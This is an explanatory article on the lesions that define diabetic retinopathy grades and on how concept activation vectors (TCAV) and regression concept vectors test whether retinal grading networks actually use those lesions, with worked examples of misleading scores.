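# Explaining diabetic retinopathy grading and other retinal image models through lesions

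## Which lesions define diabetic retinopathy, and what would it mean for them to explain a network's grade?

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It is a leading cause of blindness among working-age adults. The American Academy of Ophthalmology's guideline *Diabetic Retinopathy Preferred Practice Pattern* (2019) estimates that about 35% of people with diabetes worldwide, or 93 million, have the disease, and that it threatens the sight of 28 million. The early stages usually cause no symptoms, so screening programs photograph the retina at regular intervals. Human graders search the photographs for lesions, the visible marks of damage, and give each eye a grade from 0 to 4.

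Neural networks can do the same job from a fundus photograph, which is a color photograph of the inner back surface of the eye, including the retina, its vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The network returns a grade without giving reasons. Researchers often add reasons afterwards in the terms human graders use, for example that the network chose grade 3 because of the hemorrhages. Doctors like such explanations because they can check them against the photograph. But a lesion can be present and typical of the grade without having influenced the network's output.

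### How the lesions arise and what they look like

Diabetes harms the small vessels of the retina in two ways: they leak, and later they close.

Microaneurysms, the first lesions to appear, are bulges in capillary walls that look like small red dots. When their weak walls break, they leave hemorrhages, dots or blots of blood that vary more in size and shape than microaneurysms do, as delaPava, Rodríguez and colleagues (2021) describe in *A Deep Learning Model for Classification of Diabetic Retinopathy*. Vessels also leak fluid, which thickens the retina, and fats and proteins, which settle as hard exudates. These are small white or yellowish deposits with sharp edges and often a waxy shine.

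As vessels close, parts of the retina get too little blood. Soft exudates, or cotton-wool spots, are pale patches with feathery edges. Despite the name, they are swollen nerve fibers, not deposits. In venous beading, veins alternately narrow and widen along their length. Intraretinal microvascular abnormalities (IRMA) are twisted, abnormal small vessels within the retina. In the last stage, new vessels grow on the optic disc or elsewhere on the retina (neovascularization), spreading along its inner surface and into the vitreous, the gel that fills the eye. These vessels bleed easily, and the scar tissue that follows can pull the retina loose.

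Telling these lesions apart takes judgment. For the dataset in *A Benchmark for Studying Diabetic Retinopathy* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2020), ophthalmologists outlined lesions following written rules. Where no dye photograph of the vessels existed, annotators counted a red dot as a microaneurysm if they believed it was one. They counted a microaneurysm that looked white, with no blood visible inside, as a hard exudate. The American Academy of Ophthalmology warns that IRMA may be hard to distinguish from neovascularization, which matters because neovascularization alone puts an eye in the highest grade.

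### The international scale

Wilkinson, Ferris and colleagues (2003), in *Proposed international clinical diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema disease severity scales*, published the five-grade scale that most grading networks learn. A group of 31 people from 16 countries took part. They wanted something simpler than the research standard of the time, which had 13 levels and required comparison with standard photographs. Cleland (2023), in *Comparing the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy (ICDR) severity scale*, sets its criteria beside the Scottish and English ones. They are:

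- Grade 0, no apparent retinopathy: no abnormalities.
- Grade 1, mild nonproliferative retinopathy: microaneurysms only.
- Grade 2, moderate nonproliferative retinopathy: more than microaneurysms alone, but less than grade 3.
- Grade 3, severe nonproliferative retinopathy: no sign of proliferative disease, and at least one of (a) more than 20 intraretinal hemorrhages in each of the four quadrants of the retina, (b) definite venous beading in two or more quadrants, (c) prominent IRMA in one or more quadrants.
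- Grade 4, proliferative retinopathy: neovascularization, or hemorrhage into the vitreous or in front of the retina, or both.

Doctors remember the criteria for grade 3 as the 4:2:1 rule, after the number of quadrants each one requires. To meet the hemorrhage criterion, an eye needs at least 84 hemorrhages, with 21 or more in each quadrant. An eye with 30 in three quadrants and 15 in the fourth stays at grade 2 unless it meets the criterion for beading or IRMA. An explanation that mentions only "hemorrhages" therefore cannot separate grade 2 from grade 3, because the criterion depends on their number and spread.

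The table shows which lesions can appear at each grade. The entries for beading and IRMA at grade 2 follow the American Academy of Ophthalmology's definition of moderate disease, which allows both below the severe threshold.

| Lesion | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microaneurysms | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intraretinal hemorrhages | No | No | Yes, but not over 20 in all four quadrants | Yes; over 20 in all four quadrants is sufficient | Yes |
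| Hard exudates | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Soft exudates | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Venous beading | No | No | Definite in one quadrant at most | Yes; definite in two quadrants is sufficient | Yes |
| IRMA | No | No | Yes, if not prominent | Yes; prominent in one quadrant is sufficient | Yes |
| Neovascularization | No | No | No | No | Yes; sufficient |
| Vitreous or preretinal hemorrhage | No | No | No | No | Yes; sufficient |

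The group chose these lesions for what they predict, not for how easily a grader can spot them. The American Academy of Ophthalmology's summary of the scale, *International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema Disease Severity Scales* (2002), explains that IRMA and venous beading best predict who will go on to proliferative disease, and that severe disease has its own grade because early treatment helps patients with type 2 diabetes at that stage. *Classification of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* (Wu, Fernandez-Loaiza and colleagues, 2013) reports that about half of eyes with severe disease develop high-risk features without laser treatment.

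In practice, the border between grades 1 and 2 varies. A screening study from Oslo, *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading*, counts dot hemorrhages as grade 1, whereas the original criteria allow only microaneurysms. Two networks trained on labels that nominally follow the same scale can therefore learn different definitions of "mild".

### Referable disease and macular edema

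Many networks predict only whether a patient should see an eye doctor, which is simpler than predicting the grade. *A deep learning system for detecting diabetic retinopathy across the disease spectrum* defines referable retinopathy as grade 2 or worse, diabetic macular edema, or both. delaPava and colleagues instead called an image referable if it had any lesion, which made 53% of their test images referable. Results for "referable disease" are comparable only between studies that define it the same way.

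Diabetic macular edema is a swelling of the macula, the central part of the retina that gives sharp vision. It has its own scale of mild, moderate or severe, according to how close the thickening and hard exudates come to the center. An ordinary fundus photograph is flat and does not show thickness, so graders rely on hard exudates instead. *A deep learning system for detecting diabetic retinopathy across the disease spectrum* uses exudates within 500 micrometers of the macular center as its criterion, and the Oslo study uses exudates within one disc diameter.

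Hard exudates are an imperfect substitute for edema because either can occur without the other. The American Academy of Ophthalmology describes them as a sign of current or previous edema, so they can remain after the swelling has gone. Wu and colleagues note that they are usually absent in diffuse edema, where vessels leak over a wide area. Using this substitute also limits what an explanation can show. If graders labeled edema by looking for exudates, finding that exudates accompany a network's edema predictions mostly repeats the labeling rule.

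### From image to grade

Storås and Sundgaard (2024), in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, trained a typical grading network. They took Densenet-121, an image-recognition network already trained on everyday photographs, gave it five outputs, one for each grade, and trained it further on more than 33,800 graded fundus photographs.

The network takes the photograph as input in the form of a grid of color values. Each layer computes new values, called activations, from those of earlier layers. The final layer produces five scores, one for each grade, and the network outputs the grade with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's weights so that the grade a human chose gets a higher score. This process doesn't use lesion labels. The network can lower its training error by using anything in the photograph that predicts the human's grade,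 whether it is a lesion, a laser scar from earlier treatment or a color cast from a particular clinic's camera.

Researchers use lesion concepts to connect such a network with medical knowledge. Storås and Sundgaard describe a concept as a theme or topic, such as "stripes" in ordinary photographs or "microaneurysms" in retinal ones. A lesion concept is a named type of lesion used to explain the network's output. In practice, researchers define it with one set of example images with the lesion and another without it.

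Whether a network can pick up a lesion at all depends on how many pixels the lesion fills. By convention a microaneurysm measures less than about 125 micrometers across, roughly the width of a major vein at the edge of the optic disc. One degree of the visual field covers about 0.3 millimeters of retina, so a 45-degree photograph spans about 13.5 millimeters. If that field fills a square image N pixels wide, then

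width of the lesion in pixels = 125 × N ÷ 13,500.

At 224 pixels, a common input size for networks first trained on everyday photographs, the largest microaneurysm is 2.1 pixels wide and covers three to four pixels. At the 620 pixels that Storås and Sundgaard used, it is 5.7 pixels wide and covers about 26. IRMA are even narrower, with a usual upper width of 31 micrometers according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology. That width is half a pixel at 224 and 1.4 pixels at 620.

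Shrinking an image blends neighboring pixels, so in a 224-pixel image a microaneurysm is at best a reddish tint on a few pixels, with no outline to distinguish it from dust or noise. A network might still be able to use that tint, but the statement "this eye got grade 1 because of its microaneurysms" needs much better evidence for a network that takes 224-pixel images than for one that takes 620-pixel images.

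### The images with lesion annotations

Graded photographs are plentiful, with 35,126 in the training set alone of one public collection from the screening network EyePACS, but few photographs have their lesions outlined. Storås and Sundgaard used four public datasets, and the table shows how many images in each dataset contain each type of lesion.

| Dataset | Images with outlines | Microaneurysms | Hemorrhages | Hard exudates | Soft exudates | IRMA | Neovascularization |
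|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGADR | 1,842 | 1,424 | 1,456 | 1,279 | 627 | 159 | 49 |
| DDR | 757 | 570 | 601 | 486 | 239 | not annotated | not annotated |
| DIARETDB1 | 89 | 80 | 54 | 48 | 36 | not annotated | not annotated |
| IDRiD | 81 | 81 | 80 | 81 | 40 | not annotated | not annotated |

The four sets together have 2,769 images, two thirds of them from FGADR, the dataset of Zhou and colleagues. The lesions that decide the upper grades are the rarest. IRMA appear in 159 images and neovascularization in 49, all from FGADR, so a test set of one tenth of that dataset would have about five images with neovascularization. None of the four sets outlines venous beading, so any set of lesion concepts built from them lacks one of the three criteria for severe disease. delaPava and colleagues had an ophthalmologist label beading, but only as present or absent in the whole image. It was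 present in 720 of their 3,209 training images and 47 of their 1,689 test images.

Zhou and colleagues wanted FGADR to contain images with many lesions, so they trained a grading network on EyePACS, ran it over photographs from partner hospitals, and kept high-quality ones that it graded 2 to 4. Ophthalmologists then annotated those. This selection excluded diseased eyes that the network graded as healthy or mild. Because one network had already flagged every image in FGADR, tests on it probably make networks look more responsive to lesions than they would be in an ordinary clinic.

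### Encoded, correlated, used

"Lesions explain the grade" can mean three things, and they need different evidence.

- The network encodes the lesion: from its activations, one can tell whether the photograph contains it.
- The lesion is correlated with the grade: it turns up more often in photographs with some grades than in photographs with others.
- The network uses the lesion: if the lesion changed and everything else in the photograph stayed the same, the grade or its score would change.

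Only the last of these makes the lesion a reason for the network's answer.

Any network that agrees well with human graders will give high grades mostly to eyes with many lesions, however it arrives at those grades, because the scale defines the grades by the lesions. Neovascularization means grade 4, and definite beading in two quadrants means grade 3 or 4. Even a prediction made without an image of the eye can correlate with lesions. The American Academy of Ophthalmology reports that among people with type 1 diabetes about 25% have retinopathy after 5 years, almost 60% after 10 and 80% after 15. A rule that predicted retinopathy from years with diabetes alone would therefore assign higher risk to people who have more microaneurysms on average, without using microaneurysms in the prediction.

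Lesions also occur together. The survey *The Role of Different Retinal Imaging Modalities in Predicting Progression* reports that hemorrhages are strongly related to IRMA and venous beading, which are harder to recognize. A network could therefore assign grade 3 because of an eye's hemorrhages when a human grader assigned it because of the IRMA. Both lesions would correlate with the network's output, so we could not determine from the correlation which one the network used.

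The link falls short of perfect because the labels do. In FGADR 287 images have grade 4, yet only 49 images in the whole set have neovascularization marked. At least 238 proliferative eyes must owe their grade to something else: bleeding into the vitreous, signs such as scar membranes that have no outlines in the dataset, or new vessels that the annotators missed. Messidor-2, the public dataset on which delaPava and colleagues tested, has a similar gap. Their ophthalmologist found microaneurysms in 876 images, but the existing labels record retinopathy in only 377, although by the scale a single microaneurysm rules out grade 0. (The older labels may mark only referable disease, which would account for some of this.)

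Encoding is a property of the network that researchers can measure. delaPava and colleagues took a network already trained to grade retinopathy, fed it photographs at 512 pixels, and trained separate classifiers to recognize lesions from its internal features. They measured performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The best classifiers reached 0.93 for hemorrhages and 0.81 for microaneurysms, which are at most about five pixels wide at that size. The best AUC for neovascularization was 0.97, but the test set had only 15 positive images, and delaPava and colleagues suggest that the other lesions that usually accompany new vessels may have helped. If so, the classifier recognized advanced disease in general, and the features may not encode neovascularization itself.

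A network can also encode a lesion without using it to compute the grade. Suppose the last layer computes the score for grade 4 as w · a + b, where a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Suppose also that photographs with a lesion differ from photographs without it along a direction v in the activations. Adding εv to the activations changes the score by ε(w · v). If w · v is zero, the score doesn't change, even if a classifier can accurately detect the lesion from the same activations.

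To show that a network uses a lesion to grade an image, researchers have to alter something and see whether the grade changes. They can edit the photograph. They can also build a lesion bottleneck model, which computes the grade from its own lesion predictions, and correct those predictions by hand. In a trained network, they can shift the activations along a concept activation vector, a direction that separates images with the lesion from images without it.

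## How do concept activation vectors test a grading network, and what have they found?

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) lets a researcher check, without retraining a grading network, whether it relies on hemorrhages. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. It needs the trained network and two small sets of photographs, one with the lesion and one without. These photographs can come from outside the training data, so the training data need no lesion labels. In a test on everyday pictures, 30 examples of each concept were enough to find that arms mattered more than other concepts to a network's score for "dumbbell".

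### From example photographs to a direction

The researcher picks a layer, runs both sets of photographs through the network and records the layer's activations, written f(x) for a photograph x. In a convolutional layer, the activations form a grid with many channels, which Kim and colleagues flatten into one long list. For a photograph of 620 by 620 pixels, for example, the last dense block of Densenet-121 has 1,024 channels on a 19 by 19 grid, which flatten into a list of 369,664 numbers.

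A linear classifier then learns to tell the two sets apart from these lists. It computes u · f(x) + d, where u is a list of weights and d is a constant. Training adjusts both until the result is positive for photographs with the lesion and negative for the others. The points where the result is zero form a flat boundary in the space of activations, and u is perpendicular to that boundary. Dividing u by its length gives the concept activation vector:

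v = u ÷ ‖u‖

It points from the side without the lesion to the side with it.

*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) reports that the original software's default classifier is a linear support vector machine and that logistic regression is also common. A simpler method uses no classifier. It subtracts the average activations for photographs without the lesion from the average for photographs with it.

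Finding a vector is weak evidence that a layer encodes a concept, because with 90 photographs and hundreds of thousands of activations, a flat boundary can perfectly separate almost any split of the photographs, even a random one. Kim and colleagues therefore tested their classifiers on pictures held back from training. The classifiers were accurate for colors at every layer, but their accuracy for objects and people was higher at later layers. High accuracy on new pictures is evidence that the layer encodes the concept, but not that the network uses it.

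### From the direction to a score

Let h(f(x)) be the network's score for one grade, as the remaining layers compute it from the activations. The method asks how fast this score changes when the activations move a tiny step ε along v:

S(x) = limit, as ε goes to 0, of [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] ÷ ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h lists how strongly the grade's score responds to each activation. If S(x) is positive, a small step toward the lesion raises the score for that grade in that photograph. The TCAV score summarizes the signs over all photographs that human graders gave the grade:

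TCAV score = number of photographs with S(x) > 0 ÷ number of photographs

Suppose a layer has only two activations. Photographs with hemorrhages average (4, 5) there, and photographs without them average (1, 1). Dividing the difference, (3, 4), by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). The table applies this vector to five invented photographs of grade 3.

| Photograph | Gradient of the grade 3 score | S(x) |
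|---|---|---|
| A | (1.0, 0.5) | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 |
| B | (2.0, −1.0) | 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 |
| C | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.2 |
| D | (0.5, −0.25) | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| E | (−1.0, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 |

Four of the five values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. The sensitivity for photograph A is ten times that for photograph D, but both count equally toward the score. A TCAV score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that hemorrhages account for 80% of the grade, or even that they have much effect on it.

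A TCAV score of 0 is also easy to misread, because it can reflect a strong effect. It means that a step toward the lesion doesn't raise the grade's score in any photograph, usually because it lowers the score in all of them. If the network's output didn't depend on the lesion, the small leftover values of S(x) could fall on either side of zero, and the TCAV score would tend to stay near 0.5 over many repetitions.

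### Comparing related lesions

Lesions that occur together tend to have similar vectors, because photographs with one often contain the other. Kim and colleagues propose a relative concept activation vector for such cases. Its classifier learns to separate photographs of one concept from photographs of related concepts, instead of from random photographs.

In the example, suppose photographs with IRMA average (4, 3). Subtracting this from the hemorrhage average gives (0, 2), so the relative vector is (0, 1). S(x) is now the second number of each gradient, which is positive for photographs A, C and E, so the TCAV score falls to 0.6. The relative score measures whether a shift from IRMA toward hemorrhages raises the grade's score, so a lesion can get a low relative score even when the network responds to it.

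### Could the score be an accident?

Even a meaningless set of photographs produces a vector. To filter out chance results, Kim and colleagues retrain the classifier many times, typically 500, with a different random set of negative examples each time. They then use a two-sided t-test, corrected for multiple tests, to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. This test removed "dotted", which had scored high for zebras in one layer of a network for everyday images.

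Repeating the test with different negative sets does not vary the positive examples. If the 45 photographs chosen to represent hemorrhages are also darker than average, every repetition has the same fault and the t-test can't detect it. Partly for this reason, the mathematical analysis in *α-TCAV* (2026) treats both sets as random samples.

*α-TCAV* also criticizes the all-or-nothing count. The problem is clearest when only a linear layer follows the chosen layer. The gradient is then the same for every photograph, so S(x) has the same sign for all of them and each vector gives a TCAV score of exactly 0 or 1. If S(x) is tiny in 20 repetitions, positive for 15 vectors and negative for 5, the average TCAV score is 0.75. The t-test result is significant (t = 2.5, p = 0.02), although the lesion hardly affects the grade's score.

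Averaging reduces the noise. *Translating theory into practice* trained concept vectors for diabetic retinopathy detection with STARE, a retinal dataset. It computed 100 vectors from different random subsamples and used their average direction. *α-TCAV* discusses averaging the TCAV scores of several vectors instead, and finds that this takes more computation and makes the scores underconfident. Neither method corrects for a biased set of positive photographs.

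Kim and colleagues tested the method on a case where they roughly knew the answer. They wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, varying how often the caption was wrong. To find out what each network relied on, they removed the captions and measured its accuracy. The networks still recognized cabs well, and the TCAV score for the cab image was high. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions in training became less reliable, and the TCAV score for the image rose with it. This is good evidence that the score can reflect how much a network relies on a concept. But a caption is large, and the experimenters controlled how often it matched the picture, whereas nobody controls how often IRMA accompany hemorrhages in an eye.

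### The first test on a retinopathy network

Kim and colleagues then applied the method to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy on a five-point scale. They cite Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) for this network. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, the cited paper, examines how disagreement among human graders affects the training and evaluation of such networks.

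For grade 4, the concepts relevant to the grade scored high. These were scars from panretinal laser treatment, hemorrhage in front of the retina or in the vitreous, and new vessels with fibrous proliferation (the growth of scar tissue). Venous beading, which Kim and colleagues considered non-diagnostic, scored low. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) spells out the labels in their chart.

The result for laser scars is less reassuring than it looks, because the scars come from treatment and are not a criterion for any grade on the international scale. Doctors use laser treatment mainly for advanced disease, so a network that raises its grade 4 score because of the scars is partly reproducing an earlier doctor's decision.

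The network may still use venous beading despite its low score. Beading is common in advanced disease and counts toward grade 3. Kim and colleagues mention that they used relative vectors to compare the diagnostic concepts for retinopathy. A shift away from new vessels and toward beading should lower the score for grade 4 in any network that grades accurately.

For grade 1, the result disagreed with medical practice. Microaneurysms scored high, as they should, but so did a concept labeled HMA, which is more typical of grade 2. The network also often graded mild disease (grade 1) as moderate (grade 2). Kim and colleagues considered HMA's high score consistent with this error, and the medical expert they consulted said she would like to tell the network to give HMA less weight at grade 1.

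Kim and colleagues describe HMA as "aneurysms", which is misleading because grade 1 allows only microaneurysms. In retinal grading, HMA covers both hemorrhages and microaneurysms. PhenX Toolkit's *Retinal digital photo detail grading form* has separate codes for microaneurysms only, hemorrhages only and HMA. A grading table in *Sankara Nethralaya Diabetic Retinopathy Epidemiology and Molecular Genetic Study (SN--DREAMS III)* likewise defines H/MA as the total of both lesions. HMA's link to grade 2 makes sense when hemorrhages are included. But the HMA concept also overlaps with the microaneurysm concept, so some of its high score may come from the microaneurysms in its example photographs.

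To explain why the network grades mild eyes as moderate, I think one also has to measure how a step toward HMA changes the grade 2 score in photographs of grade 1. The error depends on how the grade 1 and grade 2 scores compare, but the TCAV score for grade 1 only reflects changes in the grade 1 score. Suppose that in a mild eye the step raises the grade 1 score by 0.1 and the grade 2 score by 0.5, which pushes the network toward the wrong answer. If the two numbers were swapped, the step would push it toward the right answer, but the TCAV score for grade 1 would be the same because the grade 1 score rises in both cases.

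The evidence is also limited. Kim and colleagues cover the retinopathy scores in a short passage with a chart, and describe them only as high or low. They don't state how many photographs defined each concept, which layer they used or how often the network made the error. They also relied on one medical expert for the interpretation. The experiment is best read as showing that the method can produce medically interesting hypotheses.

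### Six lesions, grade by grade

In a fuller test, Storås and Sundgaard trained two types of network and explained the better one, Densenet-121. It graded 81.2% of the test images correctly, but its balanced accuracy was 62.3%, because healthy eyes dominate the data and it did worse on some of the other grades.

They tested microaneurysms, hemorrhages, hard exudates, soft exudates, IRMA and neovascularization. For each lesion they randomly chose 45 photographs with it and made 20 different sets of 45 photographs without it. They took the activations from the last dense block. Before using the photographs, they enhanced local contrast to make vessels and lesions easier to see.

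They also balanced the other lesions between the positive and negative sets. If hard exudates were equally common in both sets for hemorrhages, detecting exudates would not help the classifier tell the sets apart. *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, which uses the same approach on images of the digestive tract, describes this balancing as a way to obtain relative vectors. It had only two concepts, polyps and surgical instruments, and each set of 45 images included 20 with the other concept.

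Balancing the examples is harder with six lesions, and there are few photographs to choose from. All examples for IRMA and neovascularization had to come from FGADR. An advantage is that differences between datasets cannot separate the positive examples from the negative ones. But the positive set for neovascularization used 45 of the 49 available photographs, and most of them had probably also been in the network's training data, since Storås and Sundgaard used 80% of FGADR for training. The resulting vector may describe these photographs better than it describes new vessels in general.

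Because of memory limits, they computed the TCAV scores on only 50 test photographs of each grade. At a balanced accuracy of about 62%, the network would misgrade roughly 95 of 250 such photographs. The scores for a grade are therefore based partly on photographs that the network misgraded.

The table gives their ranking for the four grades with disease.

| Grade | Lesions with the highest TCAV scores | Fit with the international scale |
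|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microaneurysms | Good: the only lesion allowed |
| 2 | IRMA first; soft exudates and microaneurysms also high | Mixed: IRMA are more typical of grade 3 |
| 3 | Microaneurysms, hemorrhages, hard exudates, soft exudates and IRMA | Compatible, but not specific |
| 4 | Neovascularization first, then hard exudates and hemorrhages | Good: neovascularization defines the grade |

More lesions had high scores as the disease became more severe. Storås and Sundgaard conclude that the explanations seem to agree with established medical knowledge, and they say the next step is to get feedback from ophthalmologists.

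The results for grades 1 and 4 are the most informative, because in each a single lesion stands out and it is the correct one for that grade. At grade 3, five of the six lesions scored high, which gives a doctor little idea why the network chose severe rather than moderate disease. A concept defined by a lesion's presence or absence also omits the number of hemorrhages, which helps distinguish those two grades.

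IRMA scored unexpectedly high for grade 2. Storås and Sundgaard found that several grade 2 photographs in the datasets did contain IRMA, so they consider the high score reasonable. The grading scale allows IRMA at grade 2 as long as they are not prominent. They add that the high score may partly explain why the network graded several severe eyes as moderate, since IRMA in a severe eye could also push the network toward grade 2.

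This explanation is plausible but incomplete. IRMA appear in some grade 2 photographs, but that correlation doesn't explain why they should outrank hemorrhages or hard exudates, which are much more common in the annotated data. IRMA also scored high at grade 3. Whether they push a severe eye toward grade 2 or grade 3 depends on which grade's output score rises more, and a count of positive signs doesn't measure that. As with every lesion here, the vector might also capture something that accompanies IRMA in FGADR.

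The choice of layer also limits what we can learn from the scores. After the last dense block, Densenet-121 only normalizes the activations, sets negative values to zero, averages each channel over the grid and applies a linear layer. This is close to the case where every photograph gives the same sign for a given vector. An average TCAV score of 0.7 at this layer may therefore mean either that the lesion raises the grade's score in 70% of the photographs, or that about 70% of the 20 vectors gave a score near 1 and the rest near 0.

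Storås and Sundgaard tested significance with two-sided paired t-tests at a threshold of 0.05 and marked the lesions that failed. Six lesions at four grades make 24 tests, so about one would pass by chance if no lesion had an effect. They mention no correction for multiple testing. One false positive wouldn't change the overall pattern, but it could change the position of a single lesion such as IRMA.

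They also tried to make the concepts more precise. A photograph of an eye with microaneurysms mostly shows other things, so they made a second version of each concept image that kept only the area around the lesions. The TCAV scores did not differ significantly between the two versions, and the overall ranking stayed the same.

Storås and Sundgaard give two possible reasons. The network may learn even small lesions well enough from full photographs, or the masking may have removed too little. They set a minimum size of 520 by 520 pixels for the masked images, which left low-resolution photographs almost entirely unmasked. A crop of that size from a 620-pixel photograph keeps 70% of the area. The result justifies using full photographs to save work, as they did, but it is weak evidence that the vectors depend on the lesions.

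### Measuring vessels instead of marking lesions

Some signs of eye disease vary in degree. In retinopathy of prematurity, which affects infants born too early and can blind them, doctors look at how wide and twisted the retinal vessels are. They classify eyes as normal, "pre-plus" or "plus", and plus disease usually needs prompt treatment. *Improved interpretability for computer-aided severity assessment of Retinopathy of Prematurity* (Graziani, Brown and colleagues, 2019) replaced the yes-or-no concept with a measurement.

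Their method fits a linear regression that predicts the measurement m(x) from the activations:

m(x) ≈ v · f(x)

Scaled to length 1, v is a regression concept vector, which points in the direction in which the measurement rises fastest. The sensitivity S(x) is again the gradient of the output multiplied by v. R² measures how well the regression works. It is 1 if the activations predict the measurement perfectly and 0 if they do no better than its average.

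Graziani and colleagues started with 143 vessel measurements and kept six that separated normal from diseased eyes well and had a clear medical meaning. These were averages and medians of curvature, diameter and tortuosity. They measured tortuosity as a vessel's length along its curve divided by the straight-line distance between its ends, so a vessel 12 millimeters long with ends 10 millimeters apart has a tortuosity of 1.2.

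The grading network was an Inception-v1 trained on 3,024 images. Another network first extracted the vessels, so the grading network's only input was a vessel map of 224 by 224 pixels. On 985 test images, its accuracy was 81.5%, and its AUC was 0.97 for normal eyes and 0.93 for plus disease.

To summarize the sensitivities of a class, they used a bidirectional relevance score:

Br = R² × (mean of S ÷ standard deviation of S)

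They then divided all scores by the largest absolute value, so the scores range from −1 to 1. Median curvature had the most extreme scores, −1 for normal eyes and 1 for plus disease. More curvature thus lowers the network's score for "normal" and raises its score for "plus". Average vessel diameter scored −0.99 for normal eyes and 0.56 for plus disease. Median tortuosity also scored 0.56 for plus disease but almost 0 for normal eyes.

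These directions agree with what doctors look for, and the score keeps information that the TCAV score discards. It still doesn't measure the size of an effect directly, because it is higher when the sensitivities are more consistent. For example, two measurements could both have an R² of 0.7. If the first has sensitivities with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, its score before scaling is 1.4. If the second has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.4, its score is 0.7, although its average effect is twice as large.

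The experiment also made a vessel-based result likely because its input contained only vessels. It could show which vessel properties matter, but not whether a network given the whole photograph would use them. Only 20 test images had plus disease, so the scores for that class are based on few eyes.

The same approach can explain single photographs. The network had graded one eye with plus disease as pre-plus, and Graziani and colleagues found that more curvature and tortuosity would have raised the score for plus disease. A doctor can check the image for both features.

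Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2020) improved the regression in *Concept attribution*. They pooled each channel to its average or maximum over the grid, which greatly shortens the list of activations, and tested a penalty on large weights. R² for the vessel measurements ranged from 0.47 to 0.80, depending on the measurement, the layer and the type of pooling. In the 2019 study, tortuosity had an R² of 0 among normal eyes. Part of the improvement may come from the choice of images, because the later study fitted the regression to normal eyes and eyes with plus disease together. A direction that only separates these two groups will predict any measurement that differs between them.

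The 2020 paper also shows that a TCAV score near 0 can mean a network responds to a concept consistently, but in the negative direction. In a network that detects breast cancer in tissue images, one texture measurement had a TCAV score of 0.01 and a relevance score of −1, the strongest relevance of the four concepts.

For networks with several classes, Graziani and colleagues arrange the relevance scores in a matrix. Each entry gives a concept's effect on the output for one class in images from the same class or another. Kim and colleagues' result for grade 1 lacks one such measurement, the effect of hemorrhages on the grade 2 score in eyes with mild disease. Regression vectors would suit diabetic retinopathy well because researchers can use the outlines in datasets such as FGADR to measure the number and total area of hemorrhages, instead of recording only their presence.

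### Newer retinal work

Some later work obtains retinal concepts without concept vectors. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) takes visual concepts from MedSAM, a network that outlines structures in medical images, and verbal ones from Qwen2.5-VL, a model that processes images and text. It compares how reliable their explanations are by applying the same perturbations and evaluation to both. Unlike TCAV, which tests how a particular grading network responds to concepts, this method tests the tools that supply them.

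In *Developing Explainable Machine Learning Model using Augmented Concept Activation Vector*, Hassanpour, Oztoprak and colleagues (2024) stayed closer to TCAV but changed the photograph instead of moving the activations along a vector. They trained a small network to tell healthy eyes from eyes with severe diabetic disease, then added patterns resembling soft exudates, fatty dots or bleeding to photographs, using subsets of 50 images. Keeping the rest of the photograph the same avoids the differences between eyes that can distort a concept vector.

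They compared the 64 activations in the layer before the output with the average activations of correctly classified photographs. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction. For healthy eyes, the similarity averaged 0.864 before any lesions were added. Adding one soft exudate reduced it to 0.831, and adding several reduced it to 0.797. Bleeding reduced it most, to 0.808 with one pattern and 0.759 with several. In photographs that already showed bleeding, adding several soft exudates reduced the similarity from 0.843 to 0.746.

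Hassanpour and colleagues interpret the shift as a movement toward the diabetic class. The added patterns clearly change the network's activations, but this affects the output only if the final layer gives weight to the change. A patch's edges or color can also alter the activations, so a control that adds a patch of healthy retina by the same procedure would make the comparison more convincing.

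## Can a lesion score be high although the network does not use that lesion?

Yes, because a concept activation vector captures every systematic difference between its two sets of photographs, including those unrelated to the lesion it is named after. If the photographs with hemorrhages also contain more microaneurysms, the hemorrhage vector points partly toward microaneurysms. A network that grades by microaneurysms alone will then respond to the hemorrhage vector, so hemorrhages will get a high TCAV score.

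### Two lesions, one of them unused

Suppose a layer has two activations. The first, a1, is 1 if the eye has microaneurysms and 0 if it doesn't. The second, a2, is defined the same way for hemorrhages. The grade's score equals a1, so its gradient is (1, 0) for every photograph, and hemorrhages have no effect on the score.

A researcher collects photographs with and without hemorrhages. The two lesions tend to occur together, so 90% of the photographs with hemorrhages also show microaneurysms, compared with 10% of the others. The average activations are (0.9, 1.0) with hemorrhages and (0.1, 0) without them, a difference of (0.8, 1.0). Dividing this by its length, 1.28, gives the concept vector and the derivative:

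v = (0.62, 0.78)

S(x) = (1, 0) · (0.62, 0.78) = 0.62

The derivative is positive for every photograph, so hemorrhages get a TCAV score of 1, the highest possible. This score would also pass the significance test, because every new negative set with the same imbalance gives about the same vector.

Now suppose the researcher balances the sets, so that half the photographs in each show microaneurysms. The averages become (0.5, 1.0) and (0.5, 0), the vector is (0, 1) and the derivative is 0. No photograph counts as positive, so the TCAV score is 0. (With real photographs, small errors in the vector would scatter the derivatives around zero and the score around 0.5.)

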